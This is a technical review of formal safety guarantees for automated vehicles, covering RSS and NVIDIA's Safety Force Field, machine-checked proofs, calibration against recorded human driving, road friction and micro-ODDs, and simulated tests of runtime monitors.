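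The duty to evade carries no guarantee comparable to that of the safe distance, because the manoeuvre has to work against only one predicted course of the other car, whereas the distance formulas cover everything the other car may do within the limits. The cap on braking can also endanger people in front of the car. If a child runs into the road and the car could brake at 10 m/s², keeping to 8 m/s² lengthens the braking distance from 50 km/h by 2.4 metres. The cap protects the people in the car behind, who chose their following distance on the assumption that the car ahead would not brake harder than that.

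### Why compliant cars never collide

The single-lane proof considers the rear car's trip as a series of safe and dangerous periods. A car at rest may not set off in a dangerous situation, so its trip begins safely. No collision can happen while the situation is safe, because it always becomes dangerous before a collision. When it does, the car gives its proper response. The distance it had at the danger threshold guarantees that it either regains a safe distance or stops before reaching the car in front. If it stops, it must wait until the situation is safe before moving again. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the next starts from the same condition as the first.

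Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the argument to every pair of cars on a road with several lanes. A dangerous episode now ends when one of the distances becomes safe again or the two cars stop approaching each other in one of the two directions.

The multi-lane version also assumes more about the other driver. On a single lane, the rear car is safe as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. With oncoming or drifting cars, the safe distance assumes that both cars make the proper response, so a car that does everything right can still be hit by one that keeps drifting.

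A car in traffic has many neighbours, and a proof about pairs of cars is of little use if the resulting duties conflict. RSS avoids such conflicts by only restricting what the car may do. For each neighbour, it caps the car's forward acceleration or forbids moving sideways, so the car can obey every restriction by obeying the strictest. The car can meet both its duty to brake at b or harder for the car ahead and its duty to brake no harder than B for the car behind, because b is smaller than B.

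The inductive proof would no longer apply if RSS also required a front car to speed up slightly when another vehicle approached fast from behind. A car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once. To resolve such conflicts, the software would have to consider all vehicles together, which takes far more computation.

### Right of way, pedestrians and hidden areas

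At junctions and merges, cars follow routes that cross. A driver on the main road would have to slow down for every car approaching from a side road if lateral distance alone decided. RSS gives one route priority and then counts two cars as safely apart in any of three cases:

- The car without priority can still stop before entering the other route.
- One car is ahead of the other, and the one behind could stop in time if the leader braked at B.
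- The cars cannot reach the same spot at the same time, whatever they do within the limits.

A traffic light only assigns priority. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, drivers with a green light must still brake for it if they have enough room. These rules assume that everyone knows which route has priority. If a car could be following any of several routes, other cars must satisfy the rules for all of them.

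RSS applies the same method to pedestrians, with different parameters. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and a person standing there might start walking in any direction. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they could move 50 centimetres before stopping again, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the same parameters yield about 5 metres.

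On a road with pavements, the car has priority and may assume that people stay off the road. This assumption is much stronger than the one used in the ground-robot proofs. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a crossing with a green light, and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. With the response time and brakes of the example, the car hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h even if it never accelerates. Under RSS the car is not responsible, because the pedestrian stepped out within its stopping distance of 33 metres.

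A driver who prepared for everything that might be hidden from view could never pull out from behind a building, since a fast enough car might always be coming. RSS therefore lets drivers assume that no hidden road user is moving faster than a limit set for that place. The limit also covers sideways movement, so a driver passing a parked bus need not expect something to shoot out from behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a child hidden by a parked car in the same way.

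The other is a situation that nobody could have reached while following the rules. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s, and the leader swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. To be sure of stopping in time, the follower would have to keep its full braking distance, which is 45 metres even if it brakes at 10 m/s² with no response time. Motorway drivers often keep less. RSS allows the follower to assume that the leader is at a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If the assumption is wrong, the follower may crash into the stationary vehicle without being responsible. The stationary vehicle isn't responsible either, and the leader, which broke the rules, was not in the collision.

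Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users comply with RSS, even with hidden areas. They use induction on the distance between road users to show that compliant ones behave as if they could all see each other. If two cars cannot see each other, a third must be between them, and the dangerous cases cannot arise because the third car complies with RSS towards both. But the argument as printed covers only views blocked by another road user, while the paper's first example of a hidden area is a junction behind a building. The gap can probably be closed, since compliant drivers keep to the speed limits that others assume of them. Still, it shows why Hasuo wants RSS proofs that computers can check. A software library applies RSS rules in simulators such as Baidu Apollo, but it treats the rules as already proved.

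### The machine-checked part

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Megan Strauss and Stefan Mitsch checked part of RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their proofs cover two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction or towards each other. The proof for oncoming cars uses the same minimum braking rate for both, so it doesn't cover the gentler rate that RSS allows the car on the correct side.

The model has the same form as the ground-robot models. In each cycle, both cars choose any acceleration within their limits if the distance is safe, and otherwise give the proper response. They then move for at most ρ seconds. The loop invariant for the same direction is

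x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + v₁²/2b ≤ x₂ + v₂²/2B

where x₁ and x₂ are the cars' positions. It means that if the rear car braked at b now, it would stop behind the point where the front car stops when braking at B. (The paper prints v₁ on both sides of the second inequality, but its appendix describes the invariant correctly in words.)

The example at 100 km/h shows why a cycle cannot break the invariant. If the cars start at the safe distance of 48.3 metres, 0.6 seconds of worst-case behaviour shrinks the gap to 45.9 metres. The rear car then needs 78.9 metres to stop and the front car needs 33.0, a difference of 45.9 metres, which equals the remaining gap. A computer could in principle verify the general inequality by itself, but the arithmetic was too complicated to finish in reasonable time. Strauss and Mitsch therefore split it into smaller steps that compare the distance formula with the cars'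 motion term by term.

They also proved that the distances are optimal. If two cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. This holds for the stated limits, which allow the following car to accelerate during the response time. A car whose software never accelerates while following could safely drive closer, at 32.7 metres in the example.

The proved model leaves many choices open, and a program has to settle them. Strauss and Mitsch therefore use a second logic to show that a particular controller does only what the model allows, so it inherits the safety proof. They then translate the controller into Python with rules that they prove correct. The correctness proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, and they suggest closing this gap with interval arithmetic. In one simulated test with a deliberately faulty controller, the rear car kept accelerating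 for one step too long. A ModelPlex monitor raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

The lateral rules still have no machine-checked proof. Strauss and Mitsch could treat each driving direction separately because a car has to stop before it can reverse. Sideways motion can change direction without that pause, and they leave lateral motion to future work. Their proof supports the first of the five rules, while the claims about lane changes, junctions and hidden areas rest on pen-and-paper arguments.

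### Rules that also reach a goal

Basic RSS specifies how a car can stay safe, but its proper response may leave the car somewhere useless, such as stopped in the middle lane. Hasuo and colleagues extended it to goal-aware RSS, a framework for proving that a manoeuvre is safe and achieves its purpose. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* gives pulling over as the main case.

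The extension uses statements with four parts, called Hoare quadruples:

{P} α {Q} : S

This means that if condition P holds at the start, then the manoeuvre α ends, condition Q holds when it ends, and S holds throughout. For RSS, P is the safe-distance condition, α is the proper response and S is the absence of collisions. Q is new, and could be, for example, the condition that the car has stopped at a chosen place on the hard shoulder.

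*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that such statements can be chained. If one manoeuvre leads safely from P to Q and a second leads safely from Q to R, performing them in turn leads safely from P to R. To pull over, for instance, a car might have to move into the slow lane and then stop at the right place. Engineers can derive a condition for each part and combine the conditions, instead of analysing the whole scene at once.

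As a result, a car that needs to reach the shoulder may have to start making room well before any distance becomes unsafe, because starting late could leave braking in its lane as the only safe option.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a rival derivation from the chip company NVIDIA, replaces the collection of distances with one principle. Each road user has a safety procedure, normally to brake firmly and stop moving sideways. Its claimed set is the space it could occupy at each future moment if it did anything from carrying out that procedure to braking as hard as possible. Every road user must carry out its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before claimed sets overlap.

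The proof uses a quantity called the safety potential, which is zero while two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. One way to define it is by the time between the first overlap and the moment when both cars have stopped. Its rate of change has two parts:

change in potential = part due to car 1's motion + part due to car 2's motion

A car's claimed set never grows while the car follows the safety procedure, so following the procedure never raises the potential. If both cars do at least as well as the procedure, neither raises the potential, and it cannot rise from zero. The claimed sets then never overlap, so the cars inside them never collide. The online catalogue entry *Safety Potential (SP)*, from Criticality Metrics, also describes the potential as a numerical score for how unsafe a situation is.

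Like RSS, the Safety Force Field considers cars in pairs and argues that some action always satisfies every duty. The physics of one car following another is the same in both. But Nistér and colleagues leave reaction time out of the formal constraint and expect each manufacturer to add its own margin. At 100 km/h, if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², with full braking at once, the constraint without any margin takes effect at a gap of 16 metres, compared with 48 metres in RSS. The manufacturer of a car with a response time of 0.6 seconds would have to add most of the difference. NVIDIA says that its in-car version includes margins for reaction time and other delays.

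Three further differences affect how cars behave. The Safety Force Field treats lengthwise and sideways motion together. Nistér and colleagues argue that this lets a car nose diagonally into a congested lane when it is not clear of the car behind in either direction, and that rules with separate lengthwise and sideways distances forbid this. The RSS formula supports their point, since with the example's values it still requires 3.2 metres between bumpers at 5 km/h, mostly because the rear car might accelerate.

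The second difference is that NVIDIA handles right of way in a separate layer of software. RSS lets a car with a green light assume that a pedestrian will wait, so its safety check depends on the car detecting the light correctly. The Safety Force Field does not depend on this, but it allows a car to drive into a junction, stop there and block everyone, so the separate layer has to make the car yield.

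The third concerns collisions that have become unavoidable. If a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the Safety Force Field requires hard braking regardless of who had priority. The fifth rule of RSS applies only if some manoeuvre would avoid the collision. Read literally, the RSS definitions don't require the car to brake when braking would only make the impact less severe.

Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) calls NVIDIA's Safety Force Field a close replica of RSS and matches their terms one by one, pairing "safety procedure" with "proper response" and "critical moment" with "danger threshold". It also objects that NVIDIA had not specified the safety procedure well enough for anyone to implement or judge the model. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, a software manual, lists three options: stop with the steering angle frozen, stop while going straight,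 or line up with the road and stop. These answer the objection for steering. For braking, NVIDIA's white paper describes a schedule that ramps up quickly and firmly, but gives no numbers.

### Perception errors and blameless harm

All these proofs assume that the car knows where everyone is and how fast they are moving. Weast (2020), writing on behalf of Intel, Mobileye's parent company, states in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that there should be no accidents if perception is accurate, nothing else in the vehicle fails and other road users stay within the limits.

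Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want dangerous perception errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. They distinguish misses, in which the car overlooks a danger, from ghosts, in which it sees one that isn't there and may brake hard in front of someone. Testing the whole system directly would be impractical because it would take as long as demonstrating a car's safety on the road. They therefore propose using three separate perception systems, based on different sensors, and taking the majority result.

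The majority is wrong only if two systems fail together. If each has a probability p of a miss and the same probability of a ghost in any hour, the chance of a wrong majority is at most 6cp², where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than independent ones would. With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, that chance is at most 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. Testing each system could then take on the order of 100,000 hours.

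The weak point is c. If two systems fail together 100 times as often as independent ones would, the result is 60 times the target. The 100,000 hours of recordings could not reveal this, because they would be unlikely to contain even one joint failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on physical reasoning instead. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, whereas cameras have the opposite problem. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (laser ranging), but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. This reasoning is plausible for known causes of error but provides little evidence about unknown ones.

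Weast makes a similar calculation with two systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. He is less worried about false detections because, he argues, sudden braking causes no crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Safety then depends on the assumption that human drivers do so. He also argues that RSS helps identify which errors matter, since missing an object 50 metres off the road does not change what the car has to do.

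Weast defends the limits as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do, arguing that a car prepared for any possible braking would obstruct traffic. For the occasional driver who brakes harder than assumed, he points to the fifth rule, the duty to evade. But a car blocked on both sides may be unable to evade, and the rule then does not help.

Even when every assumption holds for the car itself, the theorem guarantees only that the car will not be responsible for a collision. The pedestrian hit at 26 km/h and the driver who crashes into a suddenly revealed vehicle may both be badly hurt in accidents for which the automated car is not to blame.

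The distance formula can also be used without the RSS view of responsibility. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) uses it only as a measure of danger, to find critical moments in driving logs without deciding who was at fault.

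## Recorded human behaviour against the assumed limits

The proofs for robots and cars hold only while people stay within the assumed limits, so their practical value depends on whether people do. For example, a driver who brakes harder than the car behind assumes voids the guarantee.

Researchers can also use recordings to check whether people keep the RSS distance themselves. A driver who follows an automated car too closely breaks the RSS rules, but this doesn't affect the automated car's guarantee about the vehicle in front of it. It does mean that traffic fails to meet the condition for the broader claim that there are no collisions if all drivers comply. Short following distances also affect traffic flow, because a car that leaves much longer gaps than the cars around it holds them up or leaves room for them to cut in.

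Slow human reactions matter where the other party has to act, such as an oncoming driver who must brake or a pedestrian who must stop. They do not invalidate the following distance, because ρ in that calculation is the automated car's own response time.

### How hard people brake and how fast they react

*AV Safety Metrics* (Elli, 2021) used three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles at two places on Los Angeles freeways. Vehicles braked at 4 m/s² or harder in 0.15 per cent of the car-following cases. The RSS example at 100 km/h assumes that the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s², which nearly always leaves a wide margin in ordinary freeway traffic. But the guarantee is meant for emergencies, and the count of braking at 4 m/s² or harder does not show how many drivers exceeded 8 m/s².

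Many cars can brake harder than 8 m/s². *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that most vehicles are not built to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some on public roads probably can. Owners fit better brakes and tyres, and the driver's leg strength also affects how hard a car brakes. A limit of 8 m/s² is therefore a judgement about what drivers will do. Raising it to 1 g would lengthen the gap in the example from 48 to 57 metres.

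*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tests a model of how human drivers respond in emergencies. It compares the model's braking strength with real-world driving data from SHRP2 in the United States and ANNEXT in Africa, and its response times with a meta-analysis of simulator and field experiments. These data can show whether the model brakes and reacts like typical drivers. A safety proof needs the worst combination of late and weak braking, which cannot be determined from separate sets of aggregate figures.

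Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which suggests values for RSS, puts human response time at about 2 seconds. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both driving at 50 km/h, the safe distance is 78 metres if both respond within 0.6 seconds. It rises to 130 metres if the driver on the wrong side needs 2 seconds to respond and might accelerate until then.

The automated car's response time also needs checking. Elli assumes 0.5 seconds, but Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, cite an average of about 0.83 seconds from trials in California. With the example's other values unchanged, the longer response time raises the following distance at 100 km/h from 42.7 to 61.5 metres. A proof needs the longest delay that can occur, so even this average is too low.

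### Sideways movement and people on foot

Published values for sideways movement differ widely. With the limits used in the RSS example, two cars holding their lanes need 9 centimetres between them, plus the margin for wobble. Reimann and colleagues allow 1.5 m/s² for both sideways acceleration and braking, and their formula requires 1.08 metres with the same response time.

RSS also assumes that a driver who starts to cut in too closely will stop moving sideways. *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) identifies 316 situations in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, in which a car began to change lanes with gaps of less than a second to the vehicles in front and behind. At 100 km/h, one second is 28 metres, well short of the 48 metres in the RSS example. If the vehicle behind was in the lane the driver was entering, RSS would have required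 the driver to break off the lane change.

Machinery standards commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. With that value for V, the example ground robot, driving at 1 m/s, needs 2.36 metres of clearance. A person running at 10 km/h moves at 2.8 m/s, and the robot would then need 3.66 metres. If it keeps only 2.36 metres and someone runs straight at it, they collide while the robot is still moving at 0.43 m/s, even if the monitor detects the running at the first opportunity. A limit based on walking speed is therefore suitable only where nobody runs, which is hard to ensure where there are children.

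The RSS rule for residential streets depends on the pedestrian's attention as well as their speed. Its circle of 50 centimetres around a standing pedestrian assumes that someone who sets off will stop again after half a second. A car travelling at 30 km/h, with a response time of 0.6 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², takes 2 seconds to stop. If the pedestrian accelerates at the assumed 2 m/s² and then keeps walking at 1.6 m/s, they move 2.5 metres in that time. They stay within the assumed limits on acceleration and walking speed, but they do not yield as the rule assumes.

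### How often drivers keep a safe distance

Drivers often follow more closely than RSS allows. Reimann and colleagues checked the highD dataset against the example's values (0.6 s, 5, 6 and 8 m/s²) and found 99,656 pairs of vehicles that fell below the RSS distances at some point. The dataset contains about 110,000 vehicles, but the number of pairs cannot be converted into a share of drivers or of driving time, because one vehicle can belong to several pairs and a single moment is enough for a pair to count. Some pairs may also include vehicles in neighbouring lanes, because the required sideways distance was 1.08 metres.

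Shares of time are available for a different rule. Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model*, studied a standard traffic-simulation model in which every driver has a desired gap:

desired gap = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T is the driver's preferred time gap, and Δv is the speed at which the driver is closing on the vehicle ahead. The acceleration a and braking b describe what the driver is willing or able to do. The researchers fitted these values to 3,395 episodes filmed by two drones over a Dutch motorway on one afternoon, and to 136 from a driving simulator. They then measured how much of the time drivers kept the gap the model attributed to them while also respecting its time gap and top speed.

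The median was between 38 and 90 per cent of driving time, depending on braking capability. A driver who brakes harder needs less room when closing in, so the same recorded gap can be safe for one driver and too short for another. This is also a problem for any measurement of compliance with RSS, because drones record positions and speeds but not brake condition.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applies the American three-second rule to 14.3 million data points from Waymo's Open Motion recordings. Just over half of the drivers keep the rule strictly, and on average drivers fall short of it by around 10 per cent. At 100 km/h, the rule requires a gap of 83 metres and RSS requires 48 in the example, so many drivers who break the rule would still satisfy RSS.

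The result also depends on the assumed response time. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues found in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* that human drivers do not often violate RSS if they are assumed to react fast. With the 2-second response that Intel suggests for people and the example's other values, the safe distance at 100 km/h is 136 metres, so a driver 60 metres behind the next car would violate the rule.

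Short gaps also contribute to crashes. Insufficient distance made up about 30 per cent of the driving errors recorded on German motorways in 2022, according to *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, a study by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV).

An automated car can be hit from behind without having broken any rule. *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) concludes that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety among human drivers. Suppose an automated car brakes from 100 km/h at 8 m/s², and the driver one second behind takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The follower hits it at a closing speed of 63 km/h. If the automated car brakes at only 4 m/s², the follower stops in time.

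Qi's strategy exploits this by having the automated car keep extra space ahead so that it can brake moderately. With its own braking set at 4 m/s², the car would have to stay 88 metres behind the vehicle in front instead of 48.

To make human drivers comply, Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a driver-assistance system that brakes whenever the driver comes closer than the RSS distance. Conventional emergency braking usually relies on time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 36 km/h, 3 centimetres behind another and closing at 1 centimetre per second, has 3 seconds to collision, so a conventional system would treat it as safe. RSS would treat it as unsafe because the car in front might brake. If every car had Mobileye's system, the assumption that everyone complies would no longer depend on drivers' habits, at least for following distances.

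### Fitting the limits to recorded driving

To make RSS usable, researchers have looked for parameter values that bring its distances closer to human practice. Much of this work uses highD. According to Lin and colleagues, Naumann and colleagues, and later Königshof and colleagues, used it to select values for the lengthwise and sideways distances, aiming to verify safety thoroughly without impeding traffic. *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to overtaking. These studies and the count by Reimann and colleagues use the same 16.5 hours of traffic, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between separate recordings.

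Elli's calibration chooses the values that minimise the difference between the RSS distance and the gaps drivers kept, on the condition that the distance fitted to safe episodes is at least as long as the gaps seen in critical ones. According to *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021), which also uses data from Los Angeles, checking the two kinds of episode against each other is appealing because the method needs few critical events or collisions, which are rare.

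The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds, but different combinations of values can produce the same gap, so this figure does not measure how fast drivers react. In the example at 100 km/h, the safe distance is 48.3 metres either with a response time of 0.6 seconds and full acceleration during that time, or with a response time of 1.16 seconds and no acceleration. These values describe very different drivers, who cannot be told apart from gaps at that speed.

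Fitting a safety rule to common practice is also circular, because it makes common practice safe by definition. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, the fitted values will tend to allow those short gaps. Elli presents the method as a way for regulators to set the level of risk they want, which describes its use better than calling it a search for the true limits.

The cautious values Intel suggests lead to safe distances of 40 to 80 metres at city speeds, where the usual rule of thumb is 25 metres. If a car kept a distance of 80 metres in a city, other drivers would constantly move into the gap, and the car would then have to fall back again. Weast calls the choice of values a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

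Some ways of shortening the gap do not reduce safety. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) used naturalistic driving data from Shanghai and found the original distance overly conservative. Lin and colleagues explain that the study replaces the rear car's maximum acceleration with its acceleration in the previous time step and a standstill gap. This change concerns the automated car itself, whose software can guarantee that it will not accelerate harder during the response time. In the RSS example, ruling out acceleration shortens the gap by about a third.

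Lowering the braking expected of the car ahead from 8 to 6 m/s² would save a similar amount, but the guarantee would then hold only if the driver ahead never braked harder than 6 m/s². *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) infers acceleration and braking limits from recorded trajectories and uses a reaction time of 0.8 seconds on highways. It aims to predict where vehicles will go, and typical values work well for that. A guarantee needs a limit that drivers will not exceed, and they may brake harder than anyone did in the recordings.

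Cut-ins involve the same choice between comfort and caution. According to Adjenughwure and colleagues, an earlier study by Liu and colleagues tuned an adaptive cruise control to reduce how long the time to collision stayed short and to keep close to the RSS distance. The tuned controller handled cut-ins more safely than the original. This is evidence for using RSS as a design target, even if its assumed limits do not hold for every driver.

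One set of values is also unlikely to suit all conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026), drawing on several calibration studies, warns that values matching average human behaviour may be too lax in bad conditions and needlessly strict in good ones.

### Friction, slopes and brakes

Koopman and two colleagues examined how much physical conditions can change the safe distance. Intel supported their project and employed one of them, Weast.

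Braking depends on friction between tyres and road. On a flat road, the hardest possible deceleration is g times the coefficient of friction μ, so a value of 0.7 allows 6.9 m/s². On a downhill slope at angle θ, the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forwards, which leaves

deceleration = g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

A 10 per cent downhill slope reduces a car's maximum deceleration by about 1 m/s² on any surface. This is a moderate loss on dry asphalt, but on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 it removes all of the car's braking, so no following distance is long enough to guarantee that the car will stop.

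Bends reduce braking further because the tyres must also supply the sideways force that turns the car. If they can provide 6.9 m/s² in total and the bend takes 4, about 5.6 remains for braking. Banking can raise or lower the total, depending on which way the road tilts.

The car's estimate of its own braking may also be wrong. Brakes fade when they overheat, lose grip after a splash from a puddle and wear out over time. Cold tyres, shallow tread and interactions with the stability control can lengthen the stopping distance. Knowing the average condition of the road does not remove the error, because the car's tyres follow a slightly different path from those of the car ahead. In snow, the car ahead may brake hard on a cleared track while the one behind slides on ice a few centimetres to the side.

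Koopman and colleagues also found that the original RSS formula fails when the rear car brakes better than the front one, and they add a second calculation for this case. During the response time, the gap shrinks by

(v₁ − v₂)ρ + (A + B)ρ²/2

and the rear car is then faster by w = v₁ − v₂ + (A + B)ρ. It gains another w²/2(b − B) before the speeds match. The car must keep the larger of this total and the original distance. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, found the same gap in RSS and offer a method that calculates safe distances for any control policy.

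The table below gives some of the distances Koopman and colleagues calculated for two cars at 90 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. The columns show the weakest braking assumed, and the rows show the hardest.

| Hardest braking of the car ahead | Own braking 0.05–0.1 g | 0.1–0.3 g | 0.4–0.5 g | 0.6–1.0 g | Over 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 m | 264 m | 5.2 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
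| 0.3–0.5 g | 664 m | 306 m | 38 m | 8.8 m | 2.6 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 338 m | 70 m | 41 m | 17 m |
| Over 1 g | 727 m | 370 m | 102 m | 72 m | 49 m |

The bottom row has no upper limit on the front car's braking, so it gives the rear car's full stopping distance. The smallest entry, 1.4 metres, comes from the second calculation; the original formula would give zero.

A car with one set of limits for all of these conditions would have to stay 727 metres behind the next one, even on a dry summer road. If its designers chose 41 metres instead, the proof would fail on ice. Koopman and colleagues reject the compromise of putting probability distributions into the formula, because it would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also object to treating a bound that is only probably true as certain, since this hides the problem.

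### Dividing the operating conditions into small regions

Their alternative starts from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which designers intend a vehicle to work. They divide this domain into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, such as dry, level motorway at 54 to 56 mph, or hills with patches of ice. Each region has strict bounds on braking and other quantities, and designers can prove the RSS distance safe within those bounds. While driving, the car estimates which region it is in and applies the corresponding distance. If it is outside all of the regions, it switches to a defensive mode, which would usually bring it to a stop.

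This confines the uncertainty to the choice of region. Koopman and colleagues would choose the region using Bayesian reasoning, which combines prior expectations with new evidence. In near-freezing temperatures, a car approaching a bridge should assume ice before it has detected any. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should expect a child to follow and slow down sharply. Late at night, with no children about, it can drive past parked cars at a more normal speed. Data from other vehicles can also influence the choice, and the car need not treat them as reliable.

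More regions allow shorter distances but take more engineering work, so Koopman and colleagues would create a separate region only if it substantially shortens the distance in a common situation and the car can recognise when it is in that region. Recognition may require active tests, such as touching the brakes occasionally to check their grip. Designers could begin with broad, cautious regions, perhaps with a limit of 20 km/h in many circumstances, and add more permissive ones later. They can also use the bounds of each region to define a physical test.

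Changing from one region to another is the hardest case. A car on dry road may be following at 41 metres when it detects that its own braking has fallen below 0.3 g. According to the table, it now needs 338 metres. The RSS proof guarantees safety only if the distance was safe when the danger began, and here the change of region makes the distance unsafe. Koopman and colleagues therefore want the car to switch regions before it reaches the ice, and some regions to allow for changing conditions from the start. But they leave the mathematics of these transitions to future work, so safety is proved only within each region.

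*VLM-CASE* uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text, to adapt the envelope to the driving context. According to the paper, earlier adaptive methods had no source of knowledge about the environment while driving. A vision-language model could detect a wet bridge or a school gate that a fixed rule would miss. But if the model chooses the limits, its mistakes can invalidate the guarantee even when the distance formula is correct.

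### Rare extremes and changing habits

No recording of practical length can establish drivers' hardest braking or longest reaction time. Each highD site covers only about 420 metres of road, which a car at 100 km/h crosses in 15 seconds. For 110,000 vehicles, that is around 460 hours of driving, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put fatal accidents at about one per million hours. *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* also notes that unknown factors outside the short stretch in view may have influenced the recorded movements.

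Larger samples are slow to rule out rare hard braking. If none of 30,000 recorded vehicles braked harder than 8 m/s², the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. An automated fleet would soon meet that many vehicles. Extrapolating from everyday braking is also risky, because extreme cases can have different causes. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a boulder falling in front of the leading car, which would stop it faster than any brakes.

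People may behave differently once they know that a vehicle will yield. Most of these recordings show people among human drivers, who might not stop for them. A pedestrian may wait at the kerb for that reason, and could start stepping out in front of cars that always brake. Such a change would not affect the top speed V in the ground-robot proofs, which is a matter of physical ability. But the RSS assumption that people keep off the road when cars have priority depends on their choices, so recordings made before automated cars became common may overstate how safe that assumption is.

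## Simulation and closed-course tests

Controlled tests, unlike recordings of traffic, let researchers decide how other vehicles and people behave. If a collision happens while they stay within the assumed limits, there is a fault in the proof, the code or the vehicle model. A collision after they exceed those limits doesn't disprove the guarantee, but the run shows how bad the outcome is when the guarantee no longer applies. Many tests mix the two kinds of run. Researchers have mostly tested their own methods.

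### A vehicle that follows waypoints

The simplest case has no other road users. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) puts an envelope around a vehicle that follows a path of straight lines and arcs. Safety here means staying within a set tolerance of the path and obeying the speed limit at each waypoint. The software that chooses the waypoints is responsible for avoiding collisions. This division makes it easier to prove that the vehicle makes progress, and the proof covers curves as well as straight lines.

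Two monitors watch the vehicle. The controller monitor checks whether the proved model allows each chosen acceleration. The plant monitor (engineers call the physical system the "plant") checks whether the vehicle then moves as the model predicts. If either check fails, the vehicle brakes. The proof still guarantees safety after a failed controller check, but not after a failed plant check, because the vehicle has already departed from the model.

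Bohrer and colleagues tested their method in AirSim, a simulator with more detailed vehicle physics than the model, and set the tolerance at 1 metre. They used three versions of a smooth steering controller, tuned for different speeds, and a fourth controller that could only steer hard left or hard right. Amateur human drivers served as the baseline. The table gives the results for the slowest and fastest smooth controllers and the humans.

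| Course | Driver | Average speed | Controller monitor failed | Plant monitor failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Slowest | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| | Fastest | 12.6 m/s | 0.2% | 14% |
| | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns | Slowest | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| | Fastest | 4.7 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21% |
| Wide, fast curves | Slowest | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
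| | Fastest | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The controller rarely chose an acceleration outside the envelope, but the simulated car often failed to follow the ideal arcs assumed by the physical model. Even so, no run violated the safety property. Only the hard-left, hard-right controller failed to finish a course, as it could not follow the long, fast curves.

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the smooth controllers on the two slower courses. On the fast course, the plant monitor failed in two-thirds of cases, so the guarantees usually did not apply. The clean record there is test evidence and does not follow from the proof.

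Faster driving violated the model more often. On the medium course, the fastest controller drove twice as fast as the slowest and had nearly twice the rate of plant failures. But the trials compare different drivers, not the same driver with and without the monitors, so they do not measure how much the envelope slows the car. The simulator also supplied exact positions and speeds. The tests could reveal a car leaving its path or breaking a speed limit, but not a collision with somebody who steps onto the path.

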